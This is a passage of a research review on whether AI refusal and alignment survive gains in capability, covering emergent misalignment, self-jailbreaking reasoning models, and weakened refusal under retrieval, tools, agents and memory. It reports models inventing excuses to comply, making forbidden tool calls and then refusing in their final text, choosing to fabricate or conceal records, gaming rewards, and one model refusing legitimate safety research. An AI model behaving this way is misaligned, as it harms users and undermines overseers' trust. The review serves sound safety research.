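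Stopping early would therefore have avoided most of the damage, but this depended on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, on average after 39% of training progress. No model could keep 90% of the skill without the misalignment. They suggest this is because bad medical advice is much closer in meaning to the test sentences, which are about harm and safety.

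In all of these experiments the skill was harmful, so the results show how bad behaviour spreads from bad examples, not what happens when a model learns something benign. The copies trained on secure code come closer to that case. GPT-4o's alignment score was 91.8% before training, 90.4% after secure code and 77.0% after insecure code. But GPT-4o could already write ordinary code, so secure-code training was hardly a capability jump. Some of the open models lost alignment after secure-code training, so harmless further training can weaken safety too.

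The study also shows why refusal alone is a poor test. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, GPT-4o refused 99.0% of the time before training on insecure code and 98.1% after. Its accuracy on a deception benchmark fell from 51.4% to 26.9%. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also found no strong signal on StrongREJECT when they trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice. They concluded that emergent misalignment mainly affects answers to harmless questions and leaves answers to harmful ones largely unchanged.

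Rao and colleagues also give a reason for caution about sudden shifts in alignment. In their first runs, a misaligned model recovered after as few as 40 examples of safe advice and then resisted attempts to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the resistance disappeared once the team matched their lengths. The team also could not consistently reproduce the sharp internal transitions reported in earlier work.

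### Are larger models more vulnerable?

With insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment in both runs for only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B. Three others showed it in one of two runs. Across all 13 models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between size and severity was 0.67 for insecure code and 0.90 for the medical data.

If larger models are more vulnerable, tests on small models could make capability jumps look safer than they are. But 200 billion weights is unlikely to be a general threshold. The medical data misaligned every model in the study, and Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models with only 0.5 billion weights with better-designed datasets. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the two largest effects might account for the whole correlation between size and misalignment from insecure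 code, and that size is confounded with model family. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 is as large as the finished version but showed misalignment in only one of its two runs.

One explanation for why the effects of narrow training spread resembles the explanation of grokking. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a conference paper, found that models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that misbehaving more broadly is a more stable and efficient solution. If so, training past mastery might push a model from the narrow solution towards the general one, much as weight decay favours the general circuit in small networks. That would fit the late onset of misalignment in models trained on insecure code, but nobody has established that this spread and grokking share a mechanism.

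### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured refusal before and after grokking. The closest, *SafeEvo* (2026), tracked the parts of Llama-3-8B that produce refusals over the first several checkpoints of its safety training, and found that the set of parts changed gradually. But the model was still learning to refuse, so the study doesn't show what happens to refusal a model has already learned when it gains a new skill.

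The Manufactoria recipe would be a good starting point for the missing study. A team could repeat the run on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, save checkpoints often, and then test those from around the breakthrough. At each one they would measure the pass rate, the share of tests passed, refusal on a fixed list of harmful requests, and honesty. As in the Tarn experiment, they could add puzzles with a harmful purpose, such as a factory that passes contaminated medicine as safe.

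A long plateau is useful here because the model trains for hundreds of steps without gaining the skill. If refusal fell during the plateau, the new skill could not be the cause. If refusal fell at the breakthrough, the skill could be the cause, but so could the weight changes, which are probably also fastest at that point. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, or 768 programs. During the plateau, fewer than eight of them were fully correct, so most problems gave the model nothing to learn from. The training signal gets much stronger once the model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others.

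Two comparisons would help separate these explanations. The first is to move the breakthrough, for example by replaying earlier successes, and see whether the drop in refusal moves with it. The second is to train another copy on puzzles the model already solves about half the time, which would give a strong training signal with much less new ability. The team could also train a copy on PREPEND puzzles with partial credit, since this changes the weights without ever producing a working program.

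Researchers would also need to check that the model was solving the puzzles honestly. If the breakthrough came from a trick that fools the tests, any loss of safety might come from learning to cheat rather than from the jump in capability. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports emergent misalignment after RL on reasoning models, and *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) studies misalignment that arises when models learn to game their rewards.

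The experiment would need modest compute by the standards of AI research. Sun and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of RL in about three days on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and the safety tests would add little to that. Because larger models may be more vulnerable, the team should repeat the experiment on the 14-billion-weight Nemotron model, which also showed a breakthrough on the HAS puzzles.

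## Does refusal survive when a model learns to reason at length?

The Manufactoria runs taught a model one kind of puzzle, whereas reasoning training improves a model at many things at once. It produces the largest gain in skill that researchers can cheaply give a small model. After this training, the model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, in which it splits the problem into parts, tries an approach, checks the result and goes back when the approach fails. Researchers teach this either through RL on problems that a computer can grade or through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce worked solutions from a stronger reasoning model.

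*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much a model can gain from learning to reason at length. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model fresh from pretraining, on 20,480 maths problems with solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard maths competition, rose from 14.7% to 66.0%. It also improved on subjects missing from the training data, rising from 44.1% to 63.3% on the science questions in GPQA and from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming benchmark. Training took 640 steps. Scores on several benchmarks dipped before they climbed, but there was no long plateau followed by a sudden breakthrough, as in grokking. The same data did little for a model with 1.7 billion weights.

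### Harmless training, harmful answers

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) tested what this kind of training does to refusal by comparing reasoning models with the safety-trained models they came from. The 2026 conference version lists nine reasoning models, with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion weights. Three of them, the s1.1 series, learned from only 1,000 worked solutions to science problems and puzzles. Two learned from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model, and two others, Nemotron and UniReason, learned through RL alone. The training covered harmless maths, science and code.

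Yong and Bach gave each model the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. A judge model read only the final answer, not the chain of thought, and rated its harmfulness from 1 to 5, with 2 as the threshold for a successful attack. This low threshold probably makes the absolute figures look worse than a stricter one would. But under the same threshold, the attack success rate was below 5% for the original models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models.

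The chains of thought contain a partial explanation. When asked for a way to steal customers' card details, one model first writes that this is a serious crime. It then writes, with no basis in the request, that the user may be a security professional testing a shop's defences, and goes on to help. Other models' reasoning treats the question as hypothetical or for a story. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, because the model produces the kind of excuse an attacker would normally have to supply. They found at least one such excuse behind 20–60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model, so a large share of the failures remains unexplained.

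The models could still recognise harm. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the chain of thought correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly whether each request was safe, the three reasoning models tested labelled 95–99% of the requests unsafe. The models had also not copied their excuses from their training material, as Yong and Bach found none of the common phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in the s1.1 data.

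### What changes inside the model

To look for a cause, Yong and Bach studied s1.1-7B alongside the Qwen model it came from. They ran Qwen on 100 safety-related questions under paired instructions, one telling it to comply and the other to refuse, and recorded its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes on to the next. The contrast between the two sets gives a direction in each layer that stands for compliance. A similar procedure, with instructions to call requests safe or unsafe, gives a direction for perceived harmfulness. The score for any moment in a model's output is then

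score at layer l = ⟨hₗ, vₗ⟩ / ‖V‖

where hₗ is the activation, vₗ is the direction, ⟨hₗ, vₗ⟩ measures how far the activation points along the direction, and ‖V‖ is the overall size of the directions in all layers.

At the end of a harmful request, before either model had written anything, Qwen's compliance score was strongly negative, while s1.1-7B's was positive in the later layers. So reasoning training had shifted the model towards complying before it wrote any justification for doing so.

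The excuses then pushed the model further towards compliance. In 102 hand-labelled cases, the researchers stopped the model at each excuse and made it rewrite the sentence until it wrote something else. On average, an excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9, while the replacement sentences changed the scores by −0.2 and 0.1 respectively. When the researchers pushed the activations back towards perceived harmfulness just after an excuse, the model refused more often, and stronger pushes produced more refusals. This is good evidence that the excuses help cause compliance, though most of it comes from one small model.

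The timing may vary between models. According to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), earlier research found that many poorly aligned reasoning models keep a strong internal signal for refusal through most of their thinking, but the signal drops sharply just before the answer.

### The 50-example repair

Adding a few safety examples to the training data prevented the damage. Yong and Bach took 50 examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 cases in which the reasoning works through a safety policy before the answer. They mixed these into the s1.1 training data and retrained the 7-billion-weight model, starting again from Qwen. The new model refused more than 95% of harmful requests on safety benchmarks and did as well as before on maths and science.

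Even with the repair, about 37% of the new model's safe answers still had an excuse in the chain of thought, but the model refused anyway, and its compliance score was lower. Because the researchers added the safety examples during the skill training, the result is better evidence about preventing the problem than about fixing a finished model.

Adding safety training to a finished reasoning model can make it refuse many more harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares versions of a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model with seven billion weights. The original refused 1.6% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 36.4% for a version with STAR-1 training and 41.2% for one trained with another method, SafePath.

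In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) got a better trade-off between safety and reasoning by having the model write its own safety training data. They put an instruction before each harmful request saying that the request was harmful and that the model should refuse. They kept the replies that a safety filter accepted, added the model's ordinary answers to harmless requests, and fine-tuned the model on both. For Qwen3-1.7B, harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 36.1% to 9.6%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 1.2% to 2.0% and the average reasoning score fell only from 64.9% to 64.4%. The method works only because the model can still write a sensible refusal when prompted.

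### Does the reasoning do the damage?

Further training of any kind can weaken refusal, sometimes after as few as 100 harmless examples, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show that reasoning is the cause. *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses several controls to test whether it is. The paper calls the effect reasoning-induced misalignment and measures it as the share of harmful requests that receive an answer rated 3 or higher on a five-point harmfulness scale.

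Their simplest test involves no training. Qwen3 models have a switch that turns the chain of thought on or off, so the same weights can be compared in both modes:

| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on | Maths accuracy, off | Maths accuracy, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% | 8.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% | 15.0% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% | 11.7% | 42.9% |
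| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% | 41.7% | 42.1% |

Harmful answers rose in all four models. In the last one, they nearly doubled while maths accuracy stayed almost the same, so thinking can weaken refusal even when it barely improves test scores.

Yan and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on maths problems. The rate of harmful answers rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points after simple sums, 1.0 after harder problems and 5.0 after GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems. As a control, they used the same kind of text but asked the models only to copy information from it. This changed the rate by −0.05 points, compared with a rise of 5.27 from the reasoning version. Exposure to maths text alone therefore did not increase harmful answers. But copying is so easy that it may also have changed the weights less, and the control does not rule out that explanation.

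Yan and colleagues blame the rise in harmful answers on habits of thought they call effort-minimizing patterns, such as looking for confirmation of a first idea, leaning on a familiar shortcut, or following only part of the instructions. They had another model rewrite a set of maths solutions in two versions of similar length, one with these habits and one without. Averaged over eight models, harmful answers rose by about 15 points after training on the version with the habits and by about 2 after training on the version without them. Five of the eight models became safer after training on the version without the habits, but Mixtral-8x7B's harmful answers rose by 29 points.

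The first of these habits closely resembles the excuses in *Self-Jailbreaking*, since in both cases a model finds reasons to continue what it has started. Both studies also found that models still recognize harm. In Qwen3-4B's activations, harmful and harmless requests stayed clearly separate whether thinking was on or off. The signals for refusing and complying, however, were separate with thinking off but overlapped inside the chain of thought.

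They disagree about the underlying mechanism. Yong and Bach contrast self-jailbreaking with forgetting, in which further training overwrites the refusal behaviour. Yan and colleagues treat the loss as a form of forgetting, caused by maths and safety competing for the same parts of the network. They identified the neurons most active when a model refuses and switched them off. Harmful answers rose by 13.3 points, and maths accuracy fell by 18.2. Switching off the same number of random neurons changed the figures by −2.2 and −7.3. They then measured how far activations shrank on safety requests (δ⁻) and grew on maths (δ⁺) during training, and combined the two:

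RAS = 2 × δ⁻ × δ⁺ / (δ⁻ + δ⁺)

Reciprocal activation shift (RAS) is high only when both changes are large. It correlated strongly with the rise in harmful answers in Qwen3-4B (0.89 across eight checkpoints) but weakly in Phi3.5-Mini (0.30). The competition for neurons looks real in some models. It is compatible with the excuses, because a weaker refusal signal would make an excuse more likely to succeed.

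Their effects also differ in size, with a few points in one study and more than 55 in the other. Yan and colleagues mostly trained on short solutions to easier problems, which changes a model much less than turning it into a full reasoning model. The two teams also used different requests and different thresholds for harm.

Ren and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled comparison, training models on the same maths questions and final solutions with and without the long chain of thought that led to them. The attack success rate (ASR) rose substantially in all three models with the chain of thought, and much less without it. A search for typical excuses found them in 67.3% of answers after training with the chain of thought, 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before training. Across checkpoints, the ASR and the share of answers containing excuses rose almost in step (a correlation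 of 0.98).

Even this control does not isolate the new ability. Without the chain of thought, the 14-billion-weight model barely improved at math, with its AIME score rising only from 14.7% to 17.0%. The two versions therefore differ in how much the model learned as well as in how it learned to think. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model learned to persist through obstacles and came to treat its own refusal as one of them. They also started from base models, so the refusals that disappeared came from pretraining rather than dedicated safety training.

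### RL may be gentler than copying

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, found that the effect of reasoning training on refusal depends heavily on the training method. They tested models on five sets of harmful requests before and after reasoning training. The share of harmful answers rose by about 25 percentage points after training on worked solutions, but fell by about 3 after RL on maths or code.

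They explain the result with a model of RL in which a penalty keeps the trained model close to the original. Suppose r is one way of responding to a request x, g(r) is its chance of earning the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. The ideal result of training is

p*(r | x) ∝ exp(g(r)/β) × p₀(r | x)

where p₀ is the original model's probability. Training makes successful ways of responding more likely and leaves the rest in proportion. If success is statistically independent of safety, the reweighting has no effect on the share of safe responses. The weak point is that the formula treats each request separately. In a real network the same weights handle maths problems and harmful requests, so training on one can change the other.

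Some changes also don't show up in the averages. On 1,000 requests from a collection called BeaverTails, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers 9.9% of the time. RL raised this to 15.7%, while two models trained from the same starting point on worked solutions reached 27.5% and 50.3%. Some of the RL models often gave harmful answers even before RL. The maths version of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, did so on 62.6% of these requests.

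Yong and Bach's results are evidence against the claim that RL preserves safety, since their two RL-only models also had attack success rates of at least 60%. The size of the reasoning gain may explain the difference. Cho and colleagues report that their RL training kept reasoning scores level or improved them modestly, so their models may not have gone through much of a capability jump. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) also reports that RL shifted toxicity further from its starting level than distillation did, which counts against a general rule that RL preserves safety. RL seems to harm safety less than training a model to copy solutions when the reasoning gain is modest, but the evidence for larger gains conflicts.

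### Why some reasoning models are among the safest

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families and found that distillation from DeepSeek-R1 consistently made models less safe. The worst case was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose attack success rate on AdvBench rose from 7.9% to 58.6% when an attacker ended the request with text imitating the start of a chain of thought. Yet the three safest models in the study were all reasoning models: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking.

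The distilled models show what happens when someone adds reasoning to a model and does little to protect its safety, while the ranking compares finished products, whose developers can train reasoning and safety together. Li and colleagues read the large gaps between families as a possible sign of how much each developer invested in safety. A GPT-OSS model's high rank is little evidence of what reasoning training did to its refusals during development.

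The ranking also favours reasoning models because it uses each model's worst result under several attacks. The most effective attack writes the opening words of the model's reply so that the model seems to have already agreed. A model that thinks at length has more chances to notice this and refuse. On AdvBench, GPT-OSS-120B resisted the strong version of this attack every time with long thinking, but with short thinking the attack succeeded 35.2% of the time.

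Without such attacks, long thinking usually looked worse. Across four models that can switch between modes, the average ASR on SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, was 16.3% with long thinking and 9.3% with short. But Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the thinking or the answer contained harmful material. Judged on answers alone, long thinking averaged 10.8%, so most of the gap came from harmful material in thinking that ended in a safe answer. Qwen3-32B still did clearly worse with long thinking (13.3% against 7.0%).

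### Does safety travel with a distilled skill?

A student model that learns from a teacher's maths solutions sees no refusals to copy, but it may still pick up some of the teacher's character. *Imprinting* (2026) compares students that learned science reasoning from a teacher trained to avoid harm, one trained to accept it or an unmodified one. The students saw answers to the same questions, with no harmful requests or refusals among them, and the study concludes that distillation can shift a student's behaviour.

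Students can also pick up unsafe habits from a teacher's work, even after researchers filter it. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 points in one setting and, in another, by 20 points more than in a control with the same format, though results varied widely between runs. But in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), students that learned from a teacher's text picked up its broad properties but mostly not a refusal that only a particular trigger could set off. Ordinary refusal also appears only under a certain condition, a harmful request, so it may be one of the harder traits to pass on through maths solutions.

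Deliberate transfer works better, as Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Can Native Safety Travel?*. Their teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, a model whose developers had built safety material into its pretraining. Most distillation has the student imitate text that the teacher wrote. Shang and colleagues used on-policy distillation instead, in which the student writes its own response and the teacher corrects it at every step. Training minimizes

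Σₗ KL(pₗ ‖ qₗ)

where pₗ and qₗ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next word fragment at position l, and KL measures how far apart they are. The teacher therefore corrects the mistakes that the student would actually make, including ones that would never occur in the teacher's own writing. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on school maths and averaged its ASR over four sets of harmful requests:

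| How the 1.7-billion-weight model got its safety | ASR before maths training | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Imitating SafeLM's text | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| On-policy correction by a teacher with ordinary safety training | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| On-policy correction by SafeLM | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| SafeLM itself, after ordinary safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% |

All five models looked safe before the maths training, but only the two that drew on safety pretraining in the right way stayed nearly as safe afterwards. The student also kept its general ability, averaging 48.2% on four benchmarks against SafeLM's 27.4%. The protection was weaker in larger models from another family. For Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate after maths training was 11.9%, compared with 16.7% for ordinary safety training. The protection disappeared when at least a fifth of the fine-tuning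 data was harmful. Safety did transfer in these experiments, but separately from any skill and through training designed to transfer it.

### Overridden, erased or never extended?

Of the three ways safety can fail, overriding fits most of this evidence. The models still recognise harmful requests, and they refuse again when researchers steer their activations or tell them that a request is harmful. Qwen3 is the clearest case. With the same weights, it refuses more often when its thinking switch is set to skip the chain of thought, which could not happen if refusal had been erased.

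Training a model to reason at length may also erase some of its disposition to refuse. In s1.1-7B, the shift towards compliance was in place before the model began to reason, and many harmful answers came without any reasoning to excuse them. The 50-example repair worked, which suggests that much of the old disposition survived. Confirming this would require comparing how readily the model relearns refusal with how readily a model that never had safety training learns it.

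Reasoning can also create requests that the old safety training never covered. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tests models on harmful goals that they can discover only by piecing together fragments spread through a long text. After extra safety training, both versions of the DeepSeek-R1 distilled model safely handled every harmful goal that they could look up in the text, but they were less reliable when they had to infer the goal.

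## Does refusal hold when a model gains tools or search but no new training?

Researchers can give a finished model documents, a browser or other tools without changing its weights, then compare its refusals with and without them, much as Qwen3's thinking switch allowed. If the model refuses less often with the tools, forgetting caused by further training cannot be the reason.

Other explanations are possible. The added text may change how the model interprets a request. The model may have learned to decline in words but not to decline actions, such as sending a command to a database. Or it may behave as before but do more damage, like the model in the Tarn example once its harmful programs began to run. Attaching a tool also usually changes the instructions and lengthens the prompt, which makes the tool's own effect hard to isolate, so the better studies include a condition with extra text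 but no extra ability.

### How much ability a scaffold adds

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common measure for such gains. Suppose a model that took C units of computing to train scores as well with an enhancement as a model trained with k times as much computing would score without it:

score(C, with enhancement) = score(k × C, without enhancement)

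The compute-equivalent gain is then k. Most of the tools, prompting methods and scaffolds in their review had a gain above 5 on benchmarks, and some exceeded 20. The team ran no experiments of its own, and the figures are for 2023 systems. Some of the enhancements, such as fine-tuning a model to use a web browser, also change the weights slightly.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt, provides a newer and more direct measurement. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, gave harmless questions to five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The models answered 4–10% correctly without documents and 82–92% correctly with documents that included the answer. That gain is as abrupt as any in the training experiments but much narrower, because the models can use the facts in the prompt but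 are otherwise no more able than before.

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* that access to Wikipedia raised a small Llama model's average answer quality from 2.15 to 2.95 on a five-point scale. On questions that needed the wider web, search produced a smaller gain, from 3.30 to at most 3.68.

### Documents and web search

Models can give unsafe answers more often when they draw on Wikipedia than when they answer from memory. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without the five most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs. Eight of the models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with the documents. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

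Only 5.3% of the document sets contained a harmful answer, and about four in five of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came from safe sets. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, and sometimes it added material from its own memory, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that the models' safety training never covered summarizing sources.

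*RAG-Safety-Bench* separates the possible causes by varying what the documents contain. The table shows how often each model correctly answered 346 harmful questions:

| Model | No documents | Documents with the answer | Documents on the topic, without the answer | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
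| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

When separate judge models rated the answers for harm, every model again did worst with documents that contained the answer and best with random documents. A longer prompt is therefore not enough to weaken refusal. But these figures reflect both what a model is willing to answer and what it knows. A model that says it found no answer in an article about birds hasn't refused on principle, and a model without documents may fail because it doesn't know the answer. An and colleagues found the same problem with Gemma-7B, which looked safe with documents but also refused 22% of harmless questions.

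Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, held the web page fixed and varied how it reached the model. Across eight open models, the share of harmful requests that got at least partial help rose from 28.7% with no page to 47.1% when the model fetched a relevant page and answered in the same exchange. The average score on their five-point harm scale rose from 1.80 to 2.66. Pasting the same text into the prompt gave 2.47, and fetching it in an earlier, harmless exchange gave 2.44. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has begun to act on it. Pages on unrelated topics did not raise the average (1.72).

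Even pages that warned against the harmful act raised the average to 2.25. The harmful details in the answers often did not appear in the pages, which suggests that the topic prompted the model to use knowledge it already had.

Compared model by model, these results agree fairly well with *RAG-Safety-Bench*, though the two studies seem to conflict overall because documents that were merely on topic had mixed effects in that benchmark. There, on-topic documents made Qwen-2.5-7B clearly more harmful and Phi-4-14B slightly more, while Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Ministral stayed near or below their usual level. The warning pages likewise had a reliable effect on three of the four Qwen2.5 models and on a small Phi-4 model, but none on Gemma-3 or Llama-3.1. Half of the models in the fixed-page study were Qwen2.5, so its average probably overstates the effect for other families.

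Commercial models changed less. The warning pages added only 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, though two Gemini models gained 0.39 and 0.61. An and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 0.7% with safe documents.

Telling a model to consider ethics and safety before it searches and answers sometimes helps it keep refusing. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, web search lowered a Llama model's refusals from 82% to 62%, and the instructions brought them back to 79%. For a small Qwen model, refusals fell from 90% to 67%, and the instructions made no difference.

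### The same model in chat and as an agent

An agent is a model inside software that lets it act, for example by clicking through a website or sending commands to a program. In an early comparison, Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-4o complied with 12% of harmful requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent, according to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025).

That comparison changes several things at once. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, broke it into steps, using the same harmful requests and eight open models. Instructions that described the model as an agent, without giving it tools, barely changed refusal. The researchers then showed the model the relevant tools but told it to reply in ordinary prose, and finally told it to act.

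| Model | Refusal in chat | Tools visible, reply in prose | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

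Between 23% and 62% of the total drop in refusal came from the model seeing the tools, before anyone asked it to use them. Chat scores were also a poor predictor of behaviour with tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused almost equally often in chat, but their refusal rates with tools differed by 68 points.

The models could still recognize harm when they had tools. The direction in each model's activations that separates harmful from harmless requests in chat also separated them fairly well with tools present (0.76 to 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance). But while the models refused even requests that registered as only mildly harmful in chat, with tools they commonly refused only those that registered as much more harmful. The experiments don't show where this difference comes from. It could arise in pretraining, safety training or training to use tools.

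Part of the gap may come from measurement, since the researchers looked for tool calls in one setting and used a judge model in the other. But Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with a stricter measure in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They counted how many of the requests a model had refused in chat led to a forbidden tool call when tools were available. The share was 52% for Qwen3-14B, 29% for Mistral-7B, 23% for Llama-3.1-70B, 13% for Gemma-3-27B and 10% for Command R 7B. Command R's share was low partly because it rarely used tools. It made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

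Gupta and colleagues also restored each model's internal refusal signal to its level in chat. This prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the models stopped calling tools altogether. A weaker refusal signal therefore only partly explains the unsafe calls.

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models that were at the frontier in early 2026, mostly with requests worded as jailbreaks. It had no chat-only condition, so the results can't show how much access to tools changed the models' behavior. They do show that a model can make a forbidden tool call and then refuse in its final text. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5.2 did this in 21% of the tests, and the other five models did so in 2–8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of the tests, compared with 21–33% for the other models, but it often made no tool calls at all.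 In tests where a model did use a tool, it avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time, depending on the model.

When Claude did make forbidden calls, it had usually identified the manipulation in its reasoning. In one case it then decided that the tools' access controls would stop anything improper, an excuse much like those in *Self-Jailbreaking*.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, report a similar gap in agents that operate a phone. One open model recognized 68.8% of the misuse tasks as harmful when asked to judge them, yet carried out almost all of them when asked to. On a real phone, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43 of 50 such tasks. The team defined misuse by six laws and regulations, so the tasks range from dangerous purchases to fake reviews and posts that flaunt wealth. Many models may never have learned to refuse the milder ones.

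Some of the most alarming figures depend on how researchers count attempts. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) reports that agent frameworks attempted about 95% or more of risky tasks whichever model they used. It counted a task as attempted if the agent went ahead in at least one of three runs. By that measure, an agent with an independent 50% chance of going ahead in each run would score 87.5% on average (1 − 0.5³).

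A scaffold can also restore refusal. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused harmful agent tasks in a basic setup. When the researchers added a separate step for reasoning about safety and made refusal an available action, both models refused more than 90% of harmful tasks and still completed 93% and 99% of harmless ones. In *Mind the GAP*, safety instructions helped all six models, raising GPT-5.2's share of tests without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%. The models' weights still held the disposition to refuse, but the original setup gave the models little opportunity to use it.

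### Longer thinking

An unchanged model can also gain ability by using more computation on each answer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), OpenAI's study of its reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini, found that they generally resisted attacks better when they thought for longer. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, including versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

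These results concern attacks. Li and colleagues mostly found the opposite when they compared long and short thinking on plain harmful requests, which contain no trick to notice.

But Wu and Xiang also found that more thinking consistently made the models less robust when the attacker could read the chain of thought. One possible reason is that a longer chain of thought has more chances to reveal something harmful. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of doing so, 100 steps would reveal something harmful about 10% of the time and 1,000 steps about 63% of the time.

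Refusals can also fall without a loss of safety. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with legitimate AI safety research, but it refused less often with reasoning (*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, 2026).

### When past actions become part of the prompt

Agents often keep a record of their past work, which helps them finish long tasks and reuse methods that worked. Even a harmless record can weaken refusal. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes cases in which an agent responded safely until it retrieved notes from ordinary past tasks. The notes were all about carrying out actions, and they led the agent to act when it should have stopped.

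*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested how models act when shown a record of harmful actions. Each of its 100 short scenarios lists three harmful actions already taken, such as paying for a leaked exam paper and studying from it. The model then chooses one of four next steps, two safe and two unsafe.

The best-aligned models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, never chose an unsafe step when given only the record of unsafe actions. When the instructions also asked the model to stay consistent with its past behaviour, these four chose unsafe steps 91–98% of the time, and some chose to fabricate records or conceal what had happened. The instruction alone did not have this effect. When it was paired with a record of safe actions, none of the 17 models chose an unsafe step more than 8% of the time. Some other models chose unsafe steps with the unsafe record alone,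 including Gemini 3.1 Pro (76%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (48%), though reordering the options cut Gemini's figure to 47%.

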